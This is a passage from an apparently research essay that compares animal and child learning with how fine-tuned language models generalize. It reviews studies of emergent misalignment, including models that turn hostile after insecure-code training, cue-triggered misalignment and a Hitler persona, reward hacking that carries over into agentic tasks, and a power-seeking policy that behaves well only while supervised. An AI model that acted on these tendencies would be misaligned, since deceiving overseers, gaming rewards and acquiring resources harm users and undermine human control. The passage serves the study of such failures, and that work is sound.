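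An experiment by Hearst and Koresko comes closer to narrowing without a penalty. They rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disk with a vertical line on it, then tested them with lines at other orientations. After two 50-minute sessions, pigeons pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one. After fourteen sessions, a different group pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line as at the horizontal one. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't predict this change. If the weights start at zero and the same cues are present on every trial, the weights grow in fixed proportion, so the response to the horizontal line should stay the same fraction of the response to the vertical one. But the rule doesn't specify how a bird's expectation translates into pecks, and a nonlinear translation could produce the change.

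### Cues that take credit

In overshadowing, an animal that learns about two cues together responds less to each one alone than an animal that learned about them separately. The loss is usually greatest for the weaker cue. For example, if a bright light and a faint tone always precede food together, the animal learns mostly about the light and responds little to the tone alone. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this happens because the cues share credit, as already described for linear models.

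Earlier learning about one cue can block learning about another. In Kamin's blocking experiments, rats first learned that one cue predicted a shock, and then received the shock after that cue and a new one appeared together. They learned little about the new cue because the old one already predicted the shock. Similarly, fine-tuning teaches a model little about a new cue if the model already shows the trained behavior almost every time.

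Rescorla and Wagner gave each cue its own salience parameter, which can account for overshadowing. Hoppe and colleagues object that salience is poorly defined and that a cue may stand out only because of what the learner already knows.

An animal's response can also weaken on a trial where the reward arrives. Suppose an animal has learned separately that a light and a tone each predict the full reward of 1. When they appear together, the rule predicts a reward of 2, so the usual reward produces an error of −1 and both weights fall. Rescorla found that animals respond less to each cue after such training. Because the error determines whether a response weakens, a developer who looks only for examples labeled as failures could miss some of the penalties in a dataset.

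Backward blocking is the clearest animal evidence against the strict claim as a claim about learning in general. Experimenters reward cues A and B together, then reward A alone. The animals then respond less to B, even though B was absent from the second phase and was rewarded every time it appeared. Plain gradient descent can't produce this drop in a linear model, because it leaves the weight of an absent cue unchanged.

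Gershman explains the effect with a Kalman filter, which tracks both the weights and the uncertainty about them. With little noise and equal initial uncertainty, rewarding A and B together sets each weight to 0.5 and constrains their sum to 1. When A alone then brings the full reward, its weight rises to 1 and B's falls to 0. Animals also show the reverse. If A stops bringing reward after overshadowing, their response to B recovers. These results suggest that animals can revise a tendency in ways that ordinary gradient descent cannot, so a narrowing seen in animals need not occur in networks.

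### How children stop saying "goed"

Children who have learned how English forms the past tense or the plural often apply the pattern too widely and say "goed" or "mouses". They eventually stop, although adults seldom correct their grammar. Some linguists saw this as a logical problem, because hearing adults say "mice" does not rule out "mouses" for a child who accepts both. Pinker and others concluded that children must have innate constraints on what they learn.

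Corrections play some part. Adults often repeat a child's sentence in its correct form, especially after a common mistake such as "hitted". But *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations* points out that adults also reject errors with rare verbs, such as "the funny clown chuckled Lisa", though hardly anyone has been corrected for making them. Adults also reject some uses of verbs researchers have just invented.

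Ramscar and colleagues argue that a child who predicts speech gets the missing evidence from the predictions that fail. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives a simplified model of this. Let $g$ be how strongly seeing several things of any kind predicts a plural in "-s", and let $m$ be a correction that applies only to mice. A child with $g = 0.9$ and $m = 0$ expects "mouses" with strength 0.9. When someone says "mice" instead, the error is −0.9, and at a learning rate of 0.1 both weights fall by 0.09. This penalizes the child's expectation even if the child never says "mouses" aloud. Hearing "cats" and "dogs" soon restores $g$, while $m$ gradually becomes negative enough to cancel $g$ for mice, like the correction in the earlier model of a rare failing context.

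The fuller model in the paper predicted, more surprisingly, that practice with regular plurals would make younger children say "mouses" more and older children say it less. After Ramscar and colleagues gave children a memory test on items with regular plurals, errors on irregular plurals rose among four-year-olds and fell among six-year-olds. The simplified version can't explain the fall, because more regular plurals can only raise $g$ or leave it unchanged. Six-year-olds have heard "mice" many more times, which presumably matters, but the exercise that reduced their errors used words that correctly take "-s". So training in contexts that reward a tendency can sometimes help a learner restrict it.

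### Entrenchment and preemption

Researchers have two main proposals about how children learn to avoid errors in sentence patterns, such as "Daddy giggled the baby". Under entrenchment, every ordinary use of "giggle", including "the baby giggled", makes the pattern the child hasn't heard less acceptable. Under preemption, only uses that express the same meaning with a different pattern count against the error, such as "Daddy made the baby giggle".

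*Preemption versus Entrenchment* tested both by asking young adults and children aged 5–6 and 9–10 to rate such errors. The more common a verb was overall, the less acceptable the adults and older children found its errors, as entrenchment predicts. The verb's frequency in the competing pattern made no detectable difference. However, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, note that such studies have trouble separating the two, because every use that counts for preemption also counts for entrenchment. These studies also rely on word counts from public collections of text or speech, since nobody can record everything a participant has heard.

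Some narrowing may need neither kind of evidence. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* describes a third proposal, in which children learn more precisely what each pattern means. Once a child learns that "X verbed Y" implies direct physical causation, "the joke giggled him" sounds wrong, no matter how often the child has heard "giggle". The equivalent in a neural network would be learning a better feature from other data, which narrows the tendency as a side effect.

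### Penalties from prediction and penalties from reward

A language model in pretraining also learns by predicting what comes next. It gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual word. If the scores could move independently, one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ would raise the actual word's score by $\eta(1-p)$ and lower every other word's score by $\eta p$, where $p$ is that word's probability. Suppose a model gives "went" a probability of 0.6 and "goed" 0.3 after "Yesterday she". If the text continues with "went", the score of "goed" falls by $0.3\eta$, even though nobody labeled "goed" a mistake.

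Hoppe and colleagues simulated what happens without these implicit penalties. In their example, food follows a light two thirds of the time and water follows it one third. The full rule learns those proportions. When they turned off the updates for absent outcomes, the light came to predict both food and water at full strength. In the full rule, an implicit penalty lowers an expectation only to match how often the outcome occurs. Similarly, when a model predicts "couch" and the next word is "sofa", training lowers the score for "couch", but other texts that use "couch" raise it again.

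Reward training scores only what the learner tries, so a child learning this way would have to say "went" before finding out that it works better. This makes reward training much slower than prediction at changing settled habits. For example, a learner with only two options might pick "goed" 99% of the time. Under prediction, each "went" in the data lowers the log-odds of "goed" by 0.99 times the learning rate. Under the policy-gradient rule described earlier, with a reward difference of 1, the average change is 0.0099 times the learning rate, a hundred times smaller.

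Prediction has this advantage only if the data contain the better alternative where the learner expected the worse one. If the people who wrote the text shared the unwanted tendency, the learner will pick it up by learning to predict what they wrote.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The Rescorla-Wagner rule assumes a fixed set of cues, but a deep network builds its own features during training, so one update can change both a feature and the response to it. The same is probably true of animals, and *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model* (Miller, Barnet and Grahame, 1995) lists the rule's failures alongside its successes. Animal results can therefore suggest mechanisms to look for in large networks, but they can't establish how widely a tendency will spread there or how many failing examples will be needed to narrow it.

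Wang and colleagues tested one of these mechanisms. They trained small language models, with 115 million parameters, on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The models learned to prefer "Tommy made Mary laugh" to "Tommy laughed Mary". The training data contained "laugh" as a verb 1,781 times, including 99 in the "made Mary laugh" pattern. For "laugh" and five other verbs, the researchers trained some models without the uses in this pattern and others without an equal number of other uses of the same verb.

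Models that had never seen "made Mary laugh" assigned "laughed Mary" a lower probability, whereas preemption predicts a higher one. Wang and colleagues also tracked a model through training and found that an encounter with "made Mary laugh" tended to change the probabilities of both patterns in the same direction. They attribute this to verbs such as "boil" that appear in both patterns ("she boiled the water", "she got the water to boil"), from which the models learned that the two go together. Removing the "made" pattern for all verbs at once, however, had a weak effect in the direction preemption predicts.

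So even when a competing form appears where a learner could have expected the wrong one, the implicit penalty on the wrong form can be smaller than the boost it gets through shared weights. Wang and colleagues speculate that models need clearer information about the situation in which someone spoke. A child who watches Tommy make Mary laugh knows what the speaker meant and can notice which words the speaker didn't use.

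## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

The game-playing agents learned only from a single game, but a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text how people behave in many situations before a developer fine-tunes it. A little extra training can therefore strengthen tendencies that show up almost anywhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave harmful or illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology and wrote that AI should enslave humans in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code.

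In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior elsewhere. On a selected set of questions, 20% of one fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned (harmful, deceptive or hostile to people), compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Most studies of the effect ask the model the same eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the misalignment rate for the same answers, and that the test doesn't separate misalignment from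 a general loss of ability. Rates are therefore safer to compare within one study than across studies.

### Why the tendency spreads

The fine-tuning data contained only coding requests, so no example penalized a hostile answer to someone who was bored or short of money. Still, the model could have learned only to write insecure code, which would also have fit the data.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the broad and narrow solutions and finds that the broad one is more efficient and more stable. A post about the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that the broad solution reaches a lower loss on the harmful training examples, even after allowing for the size of the weight change, and that disturbing the weights damages it less. The researchers could produce a narrowly misaligned model by penalizing drift from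 the original one, but when they dropped that penalty and kept training, the model went back to the broad solution. In the linear models, an exception remained after the penalty that created it ended, unless weight decay eroded it. Here the penalty had to continue, because training on the harmful examples kept moving the model toward the broad solution.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that stayed better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. Stopping early doesn't look promising either. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten training steps, and its coding behavior changed somewhat before its answers to general questions did. Both then kept changing, and there was no clear point at which the model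 had the coding skill without the misalignment.

### Adding examples where misalignment fails

Developers can add the missing penalty in two ways. They can mix the harmful data with ordinary conversations that contain good answers, so that a misaligned reply in those conversations raises the loss. Or they can add a KL divergence term to the loss, which grows as the model's predictions move away from the original model's.

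*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other defenses on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It used four harmful datasets (insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice), each with 5,400 training examples. Mixing added about 270 ordinary conversations, or 5%, to each dataset. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

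| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| With a drift penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| With 5% ordinary conversations, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| With 5% ordinary conversations, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% |

All three defenses nearly stopped the spread. The drift penalty also kept the model from picking up almost half of the intended behavior, because Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful examples, where it directly opposed the new skill. In a harmless test that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, models trained with this penalty got at most 1% of the answers right, compared with 30–38% for models fine-tuned normally. The penalty did not lower scores on questions in Faroese, which were 45% with it and 42% without. A drift penalty computed only on prompts from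 outside the trained domain should interfere less, since it wouldn't act on the examples that teach the skill.

Kaczér and colleagues selected conversations by how badly misaligned models predicted the good answer. For each conversation they calculated

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the loss of the aligned one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps unusually low losses from dominating. They kept the conversations with the highest scores, apart from refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent. This resembles choosing maze levels by regret, because it finds the contexts where acting on the tendency costs most. It worked even though none of the misaligned models used for the selection had trained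 on the dataset under test. The scores behind the table's averages each come from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

The 5% dose is lower than the 10% that agents needed in two of the three mazes, but the task was easier in one respect because the Qwen model already gave good answers to general questions. The added conversations only had to stop the misalignment from spreading.

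### Misalignment that needs a cue

Ordinary test questions can make such a defense look more complete than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also asked questions that resembled the bad training data. They call misalignment conditional if it appears only when the prompt resembles that data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned. The tendency had spread beyond recipes but stayed within topics related to the sea.

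Dubiński and colleagues then mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Betley and colleagues had reported another group's finding that such a mixture must contain at least 75% insecure code to cause emergent misalignment. On the standard questions, Dubiński and colleagues found little misalignment in mixtures of up to 90% insecure code, with at most 0.4% misaligned answers from GPT-4o and 2.1% from GPT-4.1. The rates were much higher when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asked for the answer as a Python string. At 20% insecure code, GPT-4o then gave 22.3% misaligned answers and GPT-4.1 gave 31.2%. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%.

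For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data made almost no difference under the coding prompt. The theory predicts this when a network can tell two contexts apart. The chat examples penalized misalignment in chat, while the code examples still rewarded insecure code in a coding format, and each kind mostly determined behavior in its own context.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples alone. The rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, which is very low but still about ten times the rate without the prompt. They recount that a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code, without the later chat training, had given misaligned answers up to 65% of the time when prompts evoked coding. The chat data contained nothing like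 the coding prompt, so the penalty had weakened the tendency well beyond the context where it was applied. One difference from mixing is that the later training included no insecure code to strengthen the tendency again.

This is real narrowing, because the models were broadly misaligned before the chat training began. How quickly it happens is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, mostly because the good and bad responses differed in length. Length had apparently served as an unintended cue. When the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

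### Prompts that excuse the behavior

A third defense keeps the bad examples but adds to each one, during training, an instruction that asks for the bad behavior or makes it acceptable. The developer leaves out this instruction, called an inoculation prompt, when people use the model. The idea came partly from a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which users explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Models trained on those examples didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

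Dubiński and colleagues repeated that control experiment with GPT-4.1 and got the same result. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%).

The cues that bring misalignment back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with many ordinary ones. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With that prompt and the answer format from the Hitler examples, the model nearly always gave its name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time in models trained without inoculation. The model also adopted the Hitler persona at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".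 Results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt had much narrower triggers, but in some runs the model had tied the behavior to the prompt's wording more than to its meaning.

Two changes to training weakened these triggers. Training GPT-4.1 on bad answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, cut misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6% and removed it under similar prompts. Including full written reasoning in the examples cut the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%, though keeping only the reasoning model's answers also cut it to 6.3%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning about why the user wants a wrong answer works as a longer inoculation prompt.

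### Safety training in chat and in agentic tasks

These were small fine-tuning experiments, but in late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. They studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes how a model went from pretraining to reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in production, and became misaligned on unrelated tasks when it discovered ways to cheat on the coding ones.

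The Anthropic researchers then gave such models standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model uses tools over several steps, for example to edit files. The safety training had penalized misaligned behavior in conversation but not in agentic tasks, where it mattered most.

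The 70% figure is the worst case, so the penalty in chat did reduce misbehavior in agentic tasks somewhat. Agentic tests may also be harder to pass for other reasons. But Anthropic later gave a similar explanation for its Claude 4 models' bad behavior in agentic test scenarios. Nearly all of their training in being helpful, honest and harmless had been chat without tools. Anthropic concluded that this had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but that in agentic settings the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

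### Containment without good examples

In all these cases except inoculation, the model saw good behavior in one context and bad behavior in another during fine-tuning or later training. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether the model needs that contrast. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice. Every request ended with an instruction to respond inside start and end tags, and every answer followed it.

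Saxena then asked the models the eight standard questions, 50 times each, with and without the instruction about tags. Two other sets of models were trained, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations, again with the tags and no good examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers without the cue and then with it.

| Model | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
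| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.0% → 22.8% | 16.25% → 40.00% | 2.50% → 25.00% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.2% → 13.0% | 13.75% → 21.25% | 1.25% → 8.75% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 1.0% → 12.2% | 6.25% → 32.50% | 2.50% → 26.25% |

The medical result is the strongest evidence from language models that a tendency can stay contained without any penalty outside its context. Saxena gives a baseline misalignment rate of 9.5–23.5% for harmful medical training, presumably without the tags, so the cue, not the medical content, confined the misalignment. Models also trained on good medical answers without tags behaved almost the same, giving 0.2–0.5% misaligned answers without the cue and 11.8–21.8% with it.

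The cue also worked in altered forms. Rewording the instruction about tags cut the rate in a Qwen model from 21.8% to 10–11%. In another test, Saxena trained the model to start its responses with "it looks like a duck". Misalignment appeared in 17.5% of answers with that instruction and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", which never occurred in training. Saxena takes this to mean that the models responded to the meaning of the cue. But the two phrases share most of their words, so the test can't fully separate meaning from wording.

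Other experiments support the basic result. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code, with the same inoculation prompt in every example and no good examples. This also suppressed misalignment when the prompt was missing, although the prompt, unlike Saxena's tags, openly asked for malice.

Saxena's models were nearly free of misalignment at the start, so the experiment shows limited spread but leaves open whether an already broad tendency would narrow in the same way. It does refute the simpler idea that whatever a model learns spreads everywhere unless training penalizes it. There are two possible explanations, each with some evidence.

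### Did the cue take the credit?

As in the linear models, much of a learned response can come to depend on a cue that is present in every training example. If every example includes the instruction about tags, gradient descent can produce the harmful answers partly by strengthening the model's reaction to that instruction, so less of the change carries over to prompts without it.

Misaligned answers can be rare without the cue even if the cue accounts for only part of the change made by training. Suppose that a model starts with 0.08% misaligned answers, the rate Kaczér and colleagues measured for their Qwen model before fine-tuning, and that training raises this to 22.8% with the cue. In log-odds, the scale on which the two-option model adds contributions, the rate rises from about −7.1 to −1.2. If the cue supplied half of that rise, the rate without it would be 1.5%, and if it supplied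 four fifths, about 0.3%. A model could therefore have moved considerably toward general misalignment and still pass a test of 400 answers.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for finance, where the cue would have supplied only about a fifth of the rise in the Qwen model. The tags were the same, so the difference must come from the data or the questions. Saxena suggests that harmful financial advice is hard to isolate because ideas such as risk and investment are part of so much general knowledge. That is plausible, but medicine is also common in daily life. Another possible explanation is that one of the eight standard questions asks how to make a quick buck, which is close to the subject of a model trained to give reckless financial advice. If the model answered that question badly every time and the others well, its rate of bad answers would be 12.5%, which is within the range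 Saxena found, but Saxena reports no rates for individual questions.

If shared credit is the right explanation, training with an irrelevant cue should also reduce a tendency when the cue is absent, and varying the cue during training should bring the tendency back. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tested both predictions in several settings. Some irrelevant prompts, of the kind "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", suppressed learned traits when the prompts were absent at test time. One irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. Training with one default system prompt and testing with another also reduced it. When the researchers reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that no fixed phrase accompanied every example, the misalignment returned.

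But the effect wasn't reliable. When the trained traits were answering in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made them spread more. An irrelevant prompt didn't affect most of the medical models, and each result comes from one random seed. Kaczér and colleagues found that a fixed inoculation prompt only reduced general misalignment in their 7-billion-parameter model from 18.8% to 11.5% on average. A model can learn to tie a trait to a cue that is always present in training, but nobody can yet predict how much this will limit the trait's spread.

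A sharper test would add a small number of harmful examples without the tags. In the linear model, 1% of such examples eventually restored the full breadth of the response. The same result in Saxena's models would be good evidence for shared credit.

### Did the original good behavior survive?

Saxena's fine-tuning contained no good examples, but the models' earlier training had contained many. All three models were instruction-tuned, so they had already learned to answer ordinary questions helpfully, and misaligned answers to those questions had scored worse during that training. The pigeons in the color experiments may have been in a similar position. On this explanation, a model without the cue behaves as it did before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning never overwrote that behavior.

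Good behavior learned in earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because models that started with the same good behavior became broadly misaligned when the harmful data came without a cue. The original behavior seems to survive if training has another way to fit the harmful examples, and the cue provides one. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since shared credit determines how much the model changes on prompts without the cue, and earlier training determines what it does where that change is small.

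Some evidence suggests that earlier training matters in its own right. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the instruction-tuned version. They had to embed the questions in a coding task because the pretrained model answered everything with code, and they warn that some of these answers are hard to distinguish from insecure code. They also cite a finding that emergent misalignment is stronger in models that have had no safety training.

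The most useful experiment on narrowing would start with a model that is already misaligned everywhere. A researcher would fine-tune it on harmful examples that contain the cue, then test whether misalignment without the cue decreases. The linear theory predicts that it would mostly remain, apart from the slow effect of weight decay, because the model already gives the full harmful response and little error is left to make it learn to rely on the cue.

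Saxena's experiment also has other limits. It has a single author, and its conclusions rest on eight questions, none of which checks whether the models still give bad medical advice without the tags. All the finance and sports rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers per rate instead of the stated 400. If so, Llama's 1.25% for sports is one answer, and the gap between finance and sports is uncertain for Gemma. Saxena used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The add-on might make it easier to keep the old behavior and attach the new one to a cue, and Saxena calls full fine-tuning an essential next test.

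### Good behavior can spread too

If bad behavior can spread from code to conversation, training against it in a few contexts might reduce it in many others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They had a language model generate realistic conversations that put pressure on fifteen good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains. These conversations made up 5% of a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard training. A comparison model received only standard training, with the same amount of computation.

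The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers hadn't used in training, and significantly worse on three. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

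The reward, not the subject matter, made the difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and it showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The refusal rate on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, but among questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

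In the two-option model, this happens when updates lower the shared weight $\theta$. Rewarding an honest answer about a drug makes a dishonest answer score lower than the honest one, and some of the resulting change reaches coding, so the result is compatible with the strict form of the claim. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the health and coding tests may both depend on something like a general inclination to honesty, which would make the contexts less separate than they look.

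The training may also make good behavior harder to overwrite. When the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.46 in a model without prior reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 in the one trained on good traits. Both got worse at health questions. This fits the idea that a well-established default limits the spread of a new tendency, but the comparison can't rule out that any long run of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

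OpenAI's health conversations improved behavior in coding, while Anthropic's chat training left much of the misalignment in agentic tasks. Timing may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's model saw good examples while it was learning its other tasks, whereas Anthropic's safety training began after cheating had become a habit, and well-established habits are slow to change. The two results are also closer than they sound. On the impossible coding tasks, where a perfect score is 1, the health conversations reduced the shortfall from 0.864 to 0.600, leaving about 70% of it.

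## Whether training penalizes resource acquisition

OpenAI's researchers chose to reward honesty and could then measure how far it spread. Resource acquisition is harder to follow through a training run, because a task can reward it, ignore it or penalize it without anyone having planned this. The worry that it will spread too widely rests on four premises:

1. Acquiring resources raises reward in many training tasks.
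2. The network learns this as one tendency, which all those tasks share.
3. Training seldom penalizes the tendency.
4. A tendency that training doesn't penalize stays broad.

If all four hold, the network will also acquire resources in new situations where its developers don't want it to, which would be goal misgeneralization.

A network can acquire resources out of habit, without working out that they are useful. Ngo and colleagues describe a more calculating policy with misaligned goals, which behaves well while it expects supervisors to penalize bad behavior and seeks power more directly after deployment. Penalties during training would teach such a policy to make an exception when it is supervised, leaving its tendency to acquire resources intact elsewhere.

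The fourth premise, that a broad learned tendency narrows only where training penalizes it, is approximately true, with exceptions such as always-present cues and weight decay. There is less evidence about the other three premises, which depend on what training contains and what networks learn from it.

### How often acquisition pays

Many training tasks offer nothing to acquire. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) point out that a reward for correct answers in mathematics or coding gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources. A model that solves an equation can't keep anything that would help with the next one. Such tasks are neutral contexts, which neither reinforce acquisition nor penalize it.

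In tasks with tools, however, an agent that can run extra tests, download more data or rent a bigger machine will often score higher by doing so if the scoring doesn't penalize it. The more a developer trains on tasks like these, the more plausible the first premise becomes.

Developers may also reward acquisition directly by mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. They give a simple example in which even slightly confusing the two causes severe misalignment. A reward for running a simulated shop, for instance, might count the cash in the till as well as the customers served. Hoarding cash could then score well even when the shop needs to spend it.

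### One tendency or several

These rewards add up to a broad tendency only if the network treats money, disk space and access rights as similar. If it learned a separate habit for each, much less would carry over to a new kind of resource.

There is some evidence that a related trait, selfishness, is shared across tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximize a language model's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to betray it. Afterwards it was also more selfish in unrelated tests, including one where it divided a sum with someone who had no say in the split. This supports the second premise for selfishness. It is weaker evidence about resource acquisition, because an agent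 can acquire resources without being selfish, for example by stockpiling computing power that nobody else wants.

Even weak sharing can matter. In the simulations of reward-seeking described earlier, weak transfer between many environments considerably sped up the learning of a general skill. Nobody knows how much resource acquisition transfers between environments.

### Where acquisition can lose reward

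Acquisition can fail in training in at least four ways, but each one penalizes the tendency only under certain conditions.

| Source of the cost | Acquisition loses reward if | It loses nothing if |
|---|---|---|
| Time and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | Each step lowers the score, or the agent runs out before finishing | The limit is generous and only the result counts |
| A fixed budget | Early spending leaves too little for a later step | Money left over earns nothing |
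| Other people's claims | The reward includes their losses, or they can retaliate | The reward includes only the agent's own result |
| An explicit prohibition | The grader checks for violations | The grader checks only the finished work |

A program that scores code by running tests usually doesn't measure how many machines the agent used to write it. A budget can even encourage acquisition, because an agent that gets no reward for unspent money may as well spend all of it.

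Experiments on games between language models show that a reward can completely leave out harm to others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to play a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. If their proposals total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

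When both players ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. If the player who values the coins less asks for none, that player loses 5 points and the other gains 50, for a total of 100. Each player is in each position equally often on average, so both would score higher over many rounds if each asked for none when the coins were worth less to them.

Models rewarded only for their own points learned to be greedy in all three games and every model family that Piche and colleagues tested. In Trust-and-Split, the models honestly told each other which position they were in but still tried to take all the coins. They averaged 27.5 points a round, when about 50 was possible.

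The researchers then rewarded each model for the sum of both players' points. Greed by the player who values the coins less now lowers the reward by 45 points instead of raising it by 5, and the models learned to share almost perfectly. But they were easy to exploit, averaging 17.5 points against a greedy opponent's 50.6.

Another training method, Advantage Alignment, accounts for how a player's actions affect an opponent that is also learning. It mostly produced players that shared with cooperative partners and withheld coins from greedy ones, although two of eight training runs still produced greedy players. A new model trained against one of the successful players learned to cooperate, because greed now led to retaliation. So training on tasks that involve other people doesn't penalize taking too much unless those people's losses in some way lower the agent's reward.

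### A large gain against a small loss

Suppose acquiring resources raises reward in 40% of training tasks by 20% of the reward scale, lowers it in 5% of tasks by 1% of the scale, and has no effect in the rest. In the policy-gradient model described earlier, each group of tasks pushes on the shared weight in proportion to its share of training tasks times the change in reward from acquisition. The tasks that reward acquisition contribute 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 and those that penalize it contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the pressure toward acquisition is 160 times the pressure against it.

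The network can still learn an exception for the 5% of tasks where the tendency is penalized, but slowly. If the tendency starts at 99% everywhere, its probability in the penalized tasks first rises to about 99.96%, because the common gains keep strengthening it. The probability then takes about 5.4 million time units to fall to 50%, compared with about 216,000 if the shared weight had stayed constant. At that point, the tendency is still at 99% in tasks where it makes no difference and in any context outside training.

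Adding more tasks with nothing to acquire slows the tendency's growth and its correction equally, so the ratio stays at 160 to 1. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy would have more effect in those tasks, because it would pull the tendency back toward its original level.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If acquisition raised the score by 1% in 5% of tasks and lowered it by 20% in 40%, the same calculation would show training weakening acquisition everywhere. To test the third premise, a developer could run each training task with and without the extra resources, apply the same penalty for them as the real reward does, and record the difference in score.

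### What text and safety training add

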